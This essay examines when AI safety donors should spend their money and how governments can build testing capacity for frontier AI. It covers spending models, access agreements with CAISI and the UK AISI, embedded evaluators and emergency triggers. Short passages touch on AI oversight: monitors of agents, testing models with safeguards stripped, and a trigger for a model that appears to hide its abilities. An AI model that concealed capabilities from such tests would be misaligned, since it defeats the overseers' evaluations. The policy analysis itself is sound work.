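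### Cook and Corlouer's schedule

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) gives the most detailed model. In its model, a single funder divides spending between research and influence, which means some control over how companies and governments develop AI. Both have steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the yearly research budget produces 23 percent more new research, and doubling the influence budget adds 15 percent more influence. Influence also loses half its value in about 2.8 years and becomes more expensive as other people compete for it.

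Research and influence combine into a measure of preparedness, S. If AGI arrives, the chance that it goes well is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

where S₀ is the level of preparedness that gives an even chance and l sets how quickly the chance rises around it. The curve is S-shaped, so a little preparation achieves almost nothing, a middling amount achieves a lot, and more again adds little. A computer then searches for the schedule with the best average chance of success over all the dates on which AGI might arrive. The model gives slightly less weight to later dates, because some other disaster might come first.

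The best share of capital to spend each year until 2030 was roughly:

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

A harder problem is a reason to spend faster if AGI is close, but a reason to save if AGI is decades away. In the second case, this is probably because the funder needs a larger fortune to reach the point where extra money makes a large difference.

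Cook and Corlouer compared these schedules with simpler rules. Spending 4 percent a year forever did 2 to 39 percent worse, with the largest losses when AGI was close. Spending exactly what the investments earn did only 5 to 15 percent worse than the best schedule. (A 15 percent gain would raise a 30 percent chance of success to 34.5 percent.) These figures are rough, and for medium difficulty and a 2040 date, the paper gives the gain over the 4 percent rule as 14.9 percent in one place and around 30 percent in another.

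The inputs are rough too. Cook, who chose them, admits thinking about each for "at least five minutes", and sometimes no longer. When a later test drew nearly all of them at random, the best fixed spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. That test used few samples, but its results are a good reason not to treat 35 percent as the answer for a funder who is unsure about the date.

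### Which inputs have changed

The amount of money available has changed most. The model starts with $4 billion for AI safety, out of an estimated $32.3 billion held by donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. More than half of the $32.3 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed less than three weeks after the paper appeared. By 2026, people in the field were estimating that $40 billion or $100 billion would eventually be available for AI safety, mostly from shares in Anthropic. In the model, a funder with ten times the starting money should spend a much higher share of it each year, because it can reach the steep part of the curve.

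Cook and Corlouer's 2040 median matched the community forecast at the time on Metaculus, a forecasting website, but forecasts have since spread out. The AI Futures Project's dates now fall in or before the table's 2030 column, while the forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel falls in the 2050 column. A funder who follows the AI Futures Project should spend at least 25 to 35 percent a year, and one who follows the expert panel should spend 5 to 15 percent.

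Actual spending has grown a great deal in dollars but perhaps hardly at all as a percentage of wealth. In 2022 it was at most 3 percent. The $1.8 billion that outside funders expected to give in 2026 is 2 to 5 percent of the new estimates of available money, though those estimates include many shares that the owners can't yet sell.

Cook and Corlouer also assume that funds grow by 20 percent a year at first and by 8.5 percent eventually, in proportion to what donors already have. They acknowledge that this poorly describes the arrival of rich new donors, but after some brief experiments they doubted that correcting it would change their advice much.

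The most disputed assumption now is about how much useful research a funder can buy in the last months before AGI. Cook and Corlouer allow for a "fire alarm", a period when everyone can see that AGI is close and the funder quickly spends part of the remaining money. They assumed that by then only a few people inside AI companies could do useful research, so doubling the budget would increase that research by only about 3.5 percent. Even so, a six-month alarm in which the funder could spend a tenth of the money improved the result by 36 percent. If donors could hire AI systems to do the research in those months, holding money back would be worth considerably more.

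### The case for holding most of the money

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's 2026 podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* that large donors should do most of their spending during an intelligence explosion instead of before it. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that decades of progress might take a few years or less.

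They expect donors who take AI seriously to earn very high returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times their money, because the stock market has not priced in AI's effects. They also argue that money could still be useful after AGI, contrary to a common view. Today a charity that wants to double its work has to find and manage twice as many good people. If AI can fully replace human researchers, a donor could expand a project almost at once. Donors who adapt faster than large institutions might also find bargains then, for example by directing AI researchers towards biodefence or computer security.

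MacAskill thinks donors should keep giving now. He thinks present opportunities might justify hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that the best use of money today is often whatever will let donors give more, and faster, later. The two also discuss reasons they might be wrong. New donors could crowd out old ones, too much money could attract people who only want the money, and donors' values could change over a long period of saving. The case for holding money is much weaker for small donors, presumably because they can give to the best existing projects without giving them more than they can use. MacAskill himself worries that good philanthropy may depend on trying things in the real world and learning from the results one after another, which no amount of AI labour could speed up.

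Forethought presents the conversation as early-stage research. MacAskill had shown a draft to several people, but Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill*, whose newest entry is from June 2026, lists no paper on the subject.

### A growing fund and a shrinking share

One of those readers replied in August in Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. According to the reply, the draft suggests that a large donor might give about 5 percent of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks 30 to 50 percent would be better. It also mentions its own grant-making programme as a possible recipient of $100 million, so it has an interest in how much donors give soon.

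Its main argument is that other donors will get richer too. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year and make up half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that other people with AI shares are about to start giving will have grown to $1 trillion a year. The donor's share would then be

10 ÷ (10 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

The fund is ten times larger, but its share of total funding is fifty times smaller. Assuming a donor's effect is proportional to this share, waiting is better only if each percentage point does at least fifty times as much good during the intelligence explosion as today.

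The size of the return doesn't change this result as long as everyone earns it. If the donor's fund and the others' giving both grow 100-fold, the share is still 1 percent. To keep a large share, the donor's fund has to grow faster than the wealth of others who hold AI stock, which is much harder than growing faster than the ordinary stock market. The $100 billion figure is probably too high, but even at $40 billion a year, the share would fall to 2.4 percent.

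The weak point is the assumption that a donor's share of total funding determines their effect. This is plausible when donors compete for the same few experts, since extra money then mostly raises salaries, but less so if they can buy AI labour at a fairly stable price, because ten times the money would then buy ten times as much work. The other donors might also have different priorities. A commenter on *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) points out that money from Anthropic's staff probably won't help people who campaign for a pause in AI development, so donors who support those campaigners have less reason to fear being crowded out.

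Jeff Kaufman, who wrote that post, argues for giving early on a smaller scale. If a charity will receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year, an extra $100,000 makes up about 9 percent of its budget now but only 1 percent later. Kaufman also expects early money to help a charity prepare to use the larger sums well.

Manifund similarly argues that donations made now create better opportunities in one to five years, because organisations need time to work out what to do, and funders need practice and the chance to see which grants succeeded. *we need unhobbled donors* adds that advocacy groups need years to build a record that politicians and journalists trust, and that giving too early is a much smaller mistake than giving too late. MacAskill partly agrees, since he also wants to fund work that prepares for later giving. He and Manifund disagree about how much of today's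 ordinary grant-making counts as preparation, with Manifund thinking that most of it does.

The formula for spending at two dates shows how this disagreement could produce such different percentages. If a fund grows 50-fold and has an 80 percent chance of still being useful (s = 0.8), the donor should spend 3 percent now. If competition from other donors and the lack of established organisations make later spending a fifth as effective, s falls to 0.16 and the share to spend now rises to 44 percent. Neither side has proposed these numbers, but the example suggests that the dispute depends less on investment returns than on what money can achieve later.

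Manifund gives politics as an example of a large opportunity today, and expects people to spend $20 billion on the 2026 US elections. Some donors could take this opportunity, but US charities can't legally support candidates, so money already pledged to charities can't go to campaigns.

### Whether money will matter by then

Zvi Mowshowitz argues more bluntly against waiting. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Manifund's reply quotes him as saying that money held until the intelligence explosion will be "vastly less impactful". By then, he argues, either humanity will have lost, or things will be going well, funding will be abundant and the best chances to influence events will have passed. He accepts hedging between different futures but rejects investing in AI companies to give more later, which he thinks may also speed up the danger.

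*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) attributes the difference between MacAskill and Mowshowitz to their goals. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives, some futures would be far better than others, so steering towards the best ones may be worth more than preventing extinction. A donor who agrees has a reason to wait, because it may be easier to see how to steer once the intelligence explosion has begun. Mowshowitz mainly wants to prevent a disaster, and money can't do that if it arrives afterwards.

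Dickens's two versions differ in the same way. Donors save much more when money left over after AGI has value, even if the returns and dates stay the same. A donor should therefore decide what the money is for before choosing a spending rate.

The same forum commenter, Denkenberger, gives examples of work that cannot wait under either view, such as growing crops in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. Better software would not make the crops grow faster. Denkenberger also thinks the risks of nuclear war and pandemics will rise sharply as AGI approaches, which would make protection that arrives just afterwards much less useful.

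### How much money is coming, and how much the field can use

Most of the money in this argument comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 discussion, Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors have perhaps $400 billion in charitable assets. He thought it reasonable for them to spend 10 percent a year, or $40 billion. That would be like adding five Gates Foundations, though it would raise total US giving by less than 10 percent. It is also about an eighth of what Jones recommends spending each year on AI safety alone.

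Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, replied that in earlier waves of new wealth, even rich people gave away only 1 to 1.5 percent a year. At 1.5 percent, $400 billion would yield only $6 billion a year in donations. Reich is particularly worried about donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors their tax benefit immediately but have no deadline for passing the money on to charities. Berger is less concerned because these funds pay out around 20 percent a year on average. Reich answers that this average includes accounts that pay out nothing for decades. Nobody can check this because the industry doesn't publish figures for individual accounts.

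Only part of this money would go to AI safety. One detailed guess from 2026 starts with who owns Anthropic and how much each group will give to good safety work:

- founders own about 10 percent of the company and will give 17 percent of their holding;
- staff own about 25 percent and will give 14 percent of theirs;
- investors own about 65 percent and will give about 3.5 percent of theirs, because few of them fund AI safety.

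Together this comes to about 7 percent of the company's value. All of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, so the guess is low mainly because it assumes most of their donations will go to other causes or weaker projects.

The amount of money the field can use looks small by comparison. The same analysis assumes that safety nonprofits can use $1.5 billion a year now, that this grows by 60 percent a year, and that invested money doubles every year. Funding all of them until superintelligence would then take only about $7 billion today. That figure depends heavily on the assumed return. At 20 percent a year, five years of funding would take about $17 billion and seven years about $34 billion. The seven-year total is still well below $100 billion, but it is most of the lower estimate of $40 billion.

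A surplus doesn't mean that today's spending is high enough. Someone who will eventually have more money than good projects should fund every good project now, and the people who made these estimates mostly think donors are spending too slowly. Berger reached the same conclusion for donors who can already sell their assets. They can fill gaps that later donors would have filled anyway, and build organisations able to handle the larger sums. (Coefficient Giving is trying to do this itself, and it also funds Asterisk.)

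People who can tell a good project from a merely plausible one are scarce. When money arrives faster than funders can read applications, they tend to copy each other's grants and choose familiar kinds of organisation. The best researchers may also have to spend more time talking to donors. A funder can reduce this problem by training grant-makers early, or by giving many specialists small budgets and later enlarging the budgets of those who choose well.

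### Buying AI labour

People who expect a surplus mostly hope to spend it on AI labour in crunch time. A donor would pay for computing power to run AI systems that do safety research, much as a foundation now pays salaries. One tentative estimate is that this could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars at today's values.

By the same estimate, saving for AI labour still does less good than current grants. On its figures, another $1 billion for safety nonprofits today would do as much good as cutting the chance of an AI takeover by 0.15 percentage points, compared with 0.04 points for another $1 billion held for AI labour, or perhaps 0.1 with very good investments. These numbers are little more than guesses, as the person who made them stresses. But even on a supporter's figures, saving for AI labour makes sense only for money left over after today's good grants.

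Donors could also begin buying AI labour now. Under one 2026 proposal, funders would announce grants that let a team spend $100 million or more on computing power once it has shown that more computing power would improve safety. A team might use AI agents to search a model for harmful behaviour in thousands of realistic situations, or to monitor other agents at work. The proposal's author wants funders to spend $1 billion to $50 billion a year across the whole field within two or three years. The author works for a company that builds a monitoring product and could apply for such a grant. Announcing the grants publicly might persuade people who have built large organisations to start work that they would otherwise assume nobody would fund.

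It is hard to know what the money has bought. A team might promise to find as many "misaligned features" as possible, meaning patterns inside a model that correspond to harmful intentions. One critic points out that a well-behaved model may also contain such patterns, because it has to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it. The team could therefore find thousands of them without making anyone safer. The proposal is to stop a programme when its measure stops being useful, but this works only if somebody notices. The author also concedes that AI systems are still surprisingly weak at conceptual research, where there is no simple measure and help might be worth most.

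This problem gets worse with the more capable systems that donors would pay for in crunch time. Researchers who want to know whether an AI system can be trusted can't simply accept that system's answer. They would need other ways to check its work, such as mathematical proofs, repeatable experiments, or older models they have better reason to trust. Manifund objects that handing hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems to solve alignment sounds like "just letting AI take over". It would rather people increased their use of AI while they still have some control over it.

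Donors' money may also buy less computing power than they expect. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes an argument by Dwarkesh Patel that once AI can match top human workers, renting a chip could cost about 15 times today's price. A fund that had grown tenfold could then rent only two thirds as many chips as it could now, and one that had grown 100-fold could rent about seven times as many. Each chip would do more useful research by then, so the donor might still gain. Patel expects prices to fall again once robots can build most of the supply chain, but donors may most want to buy before then. Chip owners might also refuse to sell to outsiders, and AI companies might keep their best models for their own use.

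An organisation that secured compute in advance might help. *Just Compute* proposes a nonprofit that would buy chips and give safety researchers time on them. Its purchases would also leave slightly fewer chips for companies building more powerful models. A critic asks why one organisation should both run a data centre and judge research proposals, and why researchers would prefer its credits to cash. Researchers probably wouldn't in normal times, but in a severe shortage, guaranteed time on a machine could be worth more than the money to rent one, so the idea suits crunch time better than ordinary grant-making.

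### Extreme returns and the danger of holding AI shares

Some supporters of saving expect more than MacAskill's 10 to 100 times. One estimate is that a philanthropist who invests very cleverly and aggressively, and pays no tax, could increase their share of the world's wealth 400-fold before superintelligence. It assumes that AI companies will grow from 4 percent of global wealth to 60 percent, which would multiply an average AI investor's share by 15. The rest would have to come from borrowing to invest more and from choosing better companies than other investors do.

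This estimate is a weak basis for a spending plan, and the person who made it calls it unstable. An investor who borrows as much as they own loses everything if prices halve, even if prices later recover. Much of the growth may go to new private companies that outsiders can't invest in. Funds that have done well with small sums may not be able to do the same with tens of billions of dollars. Others in the discussion disputed the recent hedge fund returns cited to support the estimate, and a reader of Manifund's reply argued that anyone who could reliably earn such returns should start a trading firm.

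Many safety donors already have most of their wealth in AI, often in a single company. Berger warned that the $400 billion depends on the valuations of two potentially volatile businesses. Effective altruists planned around FTX money that vanished within days in 2022, and commenters on Kaufman's post were divided over whether a similar loss could happen again. One was 95 percent sure that AI is in a bubble, and another did not trust anyone to be that confident about any industry.

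A donor whose money is outside AI can be especially useful after a crash in AI shares. Suppose other donors hold $100 billion in AI shares, which are equally likely to rise tenfold or fall by 90 percent. A donor with $1 billion in the same shares will have about 1 percent of the total either way. A donor with $1 billion in cash will have 0.1 percent after a boom but 9 percent after a crash, an average of 4.6 percent. By Manifund's own measure, a donor who holds money back should therefore keep a good part of it out of AI. The argument is weaker if a crash would mean that dangerous AI was decades away, because the money would be needed less urgently. It is much stronger if share prices could collapse for another reason, such as a war or a financial crisis, while AI systems kept improving.

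## Securing access and trained people before they are needed

A government with plenty of money can still lack permission to examine a dangerous AI model, or people who know how to do it. Suppose a company tells officials that its newest model may help someone make a pathogen. To check, they need testers with security clearances, a contract that protects the company's secrets, and computers secure enough to run the model. In the United States, a top-secret clearance commonly takes several months. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, even an ambitious timetable for a secure data centre is about 18 months. Money can speed up some of this, but much of the delay comes from background checks, legal review and construction.

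Agreements with companies are also slow to reach. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests AI models, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. It didn't announce similar ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI until May 2026. Testers also need engineers inside each company who will answer their questions honestly, and that trust is hard to build during a crisis.

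### Radical optionality

Because of these delays, *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments now build the power to learn and act, but hold off on restrictive rules until it is clear that they need them. The argument rests on four assumptions: that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that its military uses will make some government oversight unavoidable, and that the ability to oversee it well takes years to build.

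Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to:

- make companies publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details privately, with independent audits to follow;
- protect employees who report serious dangers, even if their company has broken no law;
- set up secure ways to share information between agencies and with allies;
- write rules that apply only under stated conditions, and let agencies update definitions;
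- fund government testing and support independent evaluators;
- set voluntary security standards to protect model weights from theft;
- hire more experts than they currently need, and perhaps form a "reserve corps" of experts from private companies;
- avoid cancelling US state AI laws before a federal law can replace them.

A vetoed California bill, SB 1047, illustrates the case for flexible definitions. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base version. An agency could have changed the limit fairly quickly, but California would have had to pass a new law.

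Winter and Bullock say these measures would have a "negligible" effect on innovation. Their best example is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. It would have required about five companies to email the government every few months with their safety test results and details of their security. Preparing such a report takes more work than sending an email, but the companies that commented on the rule did not object to the basic idea. Audits would burden companies more, because outsiders would have to see trade secrets. *Radical Optionality* (2026), LawAI's announcement of the essay, concedes that some safety measures hold back innovation, so the claim applies only to a carefully chosen group of policies.

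The essay's claim about public money is weaker. Winter and Bullock say governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount" on these preparations, because even a 5 percent chance of making the arrival of transformative AI go better would justify the cost. They leave out how much better it would go, and they ignore the shortage of experts. Ten agencies with unlimited budgets would mostly be bidding for the same people.

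### Objections to waiting with the power ready

Libertarian critics worry that a government with new powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock admit that they can't rule this out. They reply that most of their measures let officials gather information but not forbid anything, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. They left wider emergency powers off their list because a government could abuse them. Bullock (2026) adds that companies could benefit too, because an agency that understands the technology can write narrower rules if the public suddenly demands regulation.

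But politicians can damage the agencies they supervise. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to run CAISI, then lost the job after four days. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. A reader of Bullock's article points out that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence, so the president can now dismiss its members at will. The reader doubts that such agencies can build up expert staff under these conditions.

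The America First Policy Institute, which supports the Trump administration, has the opposite fear, that a later president will divert CAISI into diversity programmes. It wants Congress to define CAISI's mission in law. People who distrust different presidents therefore have similar reasons to want a statute, though a statute would not by itself stop a president from replacing the director.

Winter and Bullock also suggest that officials should be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They argue that being good at testing models gives a government little extra power over its citizens. Their argument seems right for most tests, but less so for tests of hacking ability, because a team that learns to find software flaws for defenders also learns to exploit them.

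People who favour strict rules now object that governments may wait too long to regulate. Winter and Bullock answer that governments are bad at predicting technology. For example, the personal computer made a 1992 US law on home audio recording mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. They add that much stricter policies have no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so even people who want them should support optionality for now.

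That political judgement dates from April 2026 and has become less secure. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for urgent international agreement that humans must keep control of AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He may not get it, but strict rules no longer look so far outside ordinary politics. The essay's own assumptions also present a difficulty. If capacity takes years to build and the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, a government that starts building now and holds off on rules may have neither in time.

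The strategy's two parts, building capacity and holding off on rules, don't have to go together. Hiring testers and collecting reports is useful to people with almost any view of AI, including those who want a ban, because a ban would need people to enforce it. Holding off on rules is harder to defend where the harm is irreversible, as when a company publishes a dangerous model's weights. A government could build the capacity that Winter and Bullock describe and still immediately restrict a few actions that risk irreversible harm.

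### Access agreements at the end of 2026

Governments and independent testers now have more access to unreleased models than they did two years ago, but almost all of that access is voluntary and could be withdrawn.

| Arrangement | What the developer offers | Legally binding? | Who can end or block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Testing before and after release | No, companies take part voluntarily | The developer or the US government |
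| UK AI Security Institute agreements | Testing before release | No, companies take part voluntarily | The developer, or the US government by putting pressure on it |
| Early access for US defenders | Up to 30 days' use before wider release | No, companies take part voluntarily | The developer, or the president by changing the order |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Evaluators who work inside the company | No, these are public pledges | The company |

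CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so it can test whether a model that normally refuses to explain how to make a weapon could do so if someone stole it and removed its safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where weapons experts from other agencies can take part. But CAISI has no permanent basis in law, so an administration could close it even if every company wanted the testing to continue.

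Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more money than its American counterpart, CAISI, but less control over its access to models. The America First Policy Institute puts AISI's committed funding at over $330 million, more than ten times the $30 million that CAISI has received since 2024. The autumn 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. However, AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and the companies whose models it most needs to test are mostly American.

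In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) new models until US agencies had tested them. A US official said the aim was to secure American systems first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. AISI regained access after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* credits lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. He confirmed that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among others. He also said Britain has to be "clear-eyed" about how long any arrangement will last, because it depends on technology from abroad (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

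A seventeen-day interruption is short in a calm year, but in an emergency it could last longer than the time available to decide. Britain could pass a law requiring tests before a company sells a model there, but the company could release the model elsewhere first, and the US government could still forbid it to share anything early. AISI's best protection may be to make itself useful to the people who control access. Several other governments' institutes, including the American one, CAISI, already use AISI's free testing software, Inspect, and AISI has carried out joint evaluations with CAISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI also work on methods for verifying AI agreements and for tracing what AI agents have done. American officials who depend on such work would have a reason to keep the British testers involved.

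Britain's Budget also included £165 million for biological security, £100 million of it for a new laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in model credits and access. The credits will be useful for research, but early use of a new model would help most in an emergency, and that depends on the same two companies and on the US government.

### Early access for defenders

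Hospitals, power companies and government agencies can use a new model to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get it. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for early access. Developers can give selected federal teams up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it (Foundation for American Innovation, *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane*, 2026). A classified test determines which models are capable enough at hacking to be covered. The order also directs the US cyber security agency, CISA, to help state governments and operators of essential services get access to such models, and it creates a clearinghouse for flaws and repairs.

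An earlier version of the order allowed 90 days before wider release. Cutting that to 30 days removes more than two thirds of the benefit, because people need time to fix what they find. Suppose defenders find one flaw a day and each repair takes 20 days. With 90 days, they can repair the 70 flaws they find in the first 70 days. With 30 days, they can repair only 10, one seventh as many. If each repair took only five days, they could repair 25 flaws in the 30-day window.

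Two British government pilots used advanced AI models to identify more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. Narayan said officials were working to shorten the time it takes to fix them.

Giving more defenders access to a model also gives attackers more places to steal it from. The Foundation for American Innovation cites reports that unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos model through an outside vendor. It recommends giving access first to a few vetted teams, such as those at CISA, the National Security Agency and the national laboratories. A small water company would then have to rely on a federal team to look for flaws in the software it uses, and on its own staff to install the fixes.

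In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, but it had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This makes it hard for defenders to plan around the rules. An operator that wants to be ready should find out now which of its staff may use an early-access model, on which computers, and who can approve emergency repairs.

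### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator who already works inside a company can start investigating a problem the same day. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed having such evaluators work inside AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that month that Anthropic had committed to hosting them without waiting for its rivals, and that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same.

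METR's stay at Anthropic produced information that changed outside forecasts, which suggests that these pledges could be very useful. But because of Anthropic's redactions, readers had to trust METR on part of the conclusion. Besides access, an evaluator needs permission to publish its findings, or at least to brief a government in private.

A pledge also leaves the company in charge of who comes in and how long they stay. Embedded evaluators may become reluctant to criticise people they work with every day, or may hope for a job at the company. Rotating them every year would reduce this problem, though each new group would need time to learn the company's systems. An overlap of two or three months would let each group train the next.

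### Keeping a team ready

Testers' knowledge of AI quickly goes out of date if they only wait for emergencies. The best way to keep their skills current is to have them test each important model as it appears. They then learn how new systems behave and stay in contact with the company staff they would have to call in a crisis. Winter and Bullock similarly argue that an agency that starts handling companies' secrets only in an emergency will do it slowly and less securely.

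Routine work also gives ministers someone to ask. In November, AISI wrote to Burnham that AI companies' use of AI to build their next models had brought self-improvement without human involvement "a lot closer in recent months". It also said that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute said it was highly uncertain, and nobody can yet tell whether it is right. But it had spent three years testing these systems, and a committee formed that month would have had no such experience.

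Exercises can reveal problems that routine tests miss. In a good exercise, a company would hand over an unfamiliar model on a Friday evening, and the team would have 72 hours to get it running, test it and write two pages for a minister. The timing would also show whether the company's lawyers can be reached at a weekend. The organisers could plant a hidden fault in the model so that they know what the team should find. They should record how long each step takes and whether the team raises a false alarm.

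Staff turnover leaves an agency with fewer trained people than posts. Suppose an agency has 20 posts, loses a quarter of its staff each year, and needs 14 months to recruit and train each replacement. Five people leave each year, so on average 5 × 14/12, or about six, of the posts are empty or held by someone still in training, which leaves about 14 trained people. To have 20, the agency needs about 28 posts, or a way to make people stay longer.

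A roster of outside experts can add people cheaply. The America First Policy Institute proposes a part-time reserve whose members would keep their private-sector jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. At the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, a day costs about $750, so 60 people who train for ten days a year would cost about $450,000. Each could work another 120 days in an emergency, enough in total to fill about 28 full-time posts for a year.

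The people who know most about a company's models often work for it or own its shares. US conflict-of-interest law generally bars even part-time officials from working on matters that affect their own finances or their employer's, unless they get a waiver. Employers may also refuse to release people when their work is most valuable. A useful roster would therefore include many academics and retired engineers, and list in advance which companies each person may examine.

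### The cost of a standing team

In 2025 the highest ordinary federal salary was $195,200, and most employees could earn no more than $250,600 with bonuses. The America First Policy Institute reports that the median software engineer in the AI industry earns over $500,000. Recruits from industry may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, which can cost them more than the pay cut. If someone sells $5 million of shares that then double in value, the missed gain equals about 16 years of the difference between a $500,000 salary and a $195,200 one.

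Some experts accept lower pay to work in government. AISI has attracted strong researchers while paying less than private companies, and the US Tech Force, which places technical staff in federal agencies for one or two years, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Agencies can also use special hiring powers to pay above the normal limits for a few posts.

Suppose a standing team employs 20 people at $195,200 each, and benefits, offices and training add 50 percent. The team would cost about $5.9 million a year. If the government hired 20 people through a contractor in an emergency, at $500,000 each with the same 50 percent added, a year's work would cost $15 million. On these costs alone, the standing team is cheaper only if emergencies take up at least 39 percent of the time.

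The case for a standing team therefore depends on the time it saves and the work it does between emergencies. With a 10 percent chance of an emergency each year, hiring late costs an average of $1.5 million a year. The standing team costs $4.4 million a year more than that, or $44 million more per emergency. If late recruits would need six months to become useful, the team is worth the extra cost if it prevents about $240,000 of harm for each day it saves. Paying the team industry salaries would raise that threshold to about $750,000 a day. A serious attack on a hospital network or a bank could easily do that much damage, and the calculation leaves out the value of the team's model testing in calm years.

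CAISI has 20 to 30 full-time staff, needs expensive computing power for its tests, and has no regular annual funding. The America First Policy Institute recommends giving it $50 million to $100 million a year. Twenty salaries at the federal pay limit would use less than 8 percent of even the lower amount. An agency short of good testers should therefore ask for permission to pay them more before it asks for a much larger budget.

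## Deciding when a reserve opens, and making the promise hold

Even with a trained team and a cluster available, officials have to agree that an emergency has begun. Opening the reserve will interrupt other work, cost money and probably anger a company that disputes the evidence. Officials can settle much of this argument in advance by setting a trigger, which, unlike a signpost, requires a named person to act.

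A usable trigger has five parts. In this example, a government wants to take over a cluster and call up its outside experts if a new model becomes very good at hacking.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | How many of 20 simulated company networks the model breaks into without help |
| Threshold | Eight |
| Who decides | The head of the testing team, or a named deputy |
| How fast | Within 48 hours of the result |
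| If the measure fails | The reserve opens for 14 days if the company refuses access or the model seems to be hiding its abilities |

The head of testing can open this reserve without asking a minister, who might be abroad or under pressure from the company. The minister can still close it. Under the last row, a company cannot keep the reserve shut by blocking the test.

### When the warning is sometimes wrong

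So far in the capacity example, the planner has learned for certain whether the risk is severe before deciding whether to use the option. Real warnings are less reliable. Suppose the warning sounds in 80 percent of severe cases and 10 percent of the others, and the planner initially puts the chance that the risk is severe at 20 percent.

In 100 such situations, 20 would be severe, and the alarm would sound in 16 of those and in 8 of the 80 harmless ones. An alarm therefore raises the chance of a severe risk to 16/24, or about 67 percent. The alarm would not sound in the other 76 situations, 4 of them severe, so the chance falls to about 5 percent when there is no alarm.

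Using the option costs another 12 and prevents a loss of 100 if the risk is severe. A planner who leaves it unused can still buy late, which gains 15 in a severe case. Using the option is therefore better when

100p − 12 > 15p

which means a probability above 12/85, or about 14 percent. The planner should use the option after an alarm and leave it unused after silence. The results, after subtracting the 2 paid for the option, are:

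| Case | Chance | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, alarm sounds | 16% | 86 |
| Severe, no alarm | 4% | 13 |
| Not severe, alarm sounds | 8% | −14 |
| Not severe, no alarm | 72% | −2 |

The average gain is about 11.7, compared with 15.6 for a perfect warning and 10 for committing now. Missed cases account for three quarters of the loss from imperfect warning, because each one reduces the planner's gain by 73, while a false alarm reduces it by only 12.

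Making the alarm more sensitive can therefore increase the plan's value. If a lower threshold caught 90 percent of severe cases but doubled the false alarm rate to 20 percent, the plan would be worth 12.2, even though nearly half of all alarms would be false. A higher threshold that caught only 60 percent of severe cases, with a false alarm rate of 2 percent, would lower the value to 9.6, and committing at the start would be better. Officials may still prefer the higher threshold because colleagues will remember each time they opened the reserve unnecessarily.

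Planners can share a trigger without agreeing on the starting probability. Once they hold the option, anyone who puts the chance of a severe risk between about 2 and 43 percent should follow the original alarm. Below that range, the probability stays under 14 percent even after an alarm, and above it, the probability stays over 14 percent even without one.

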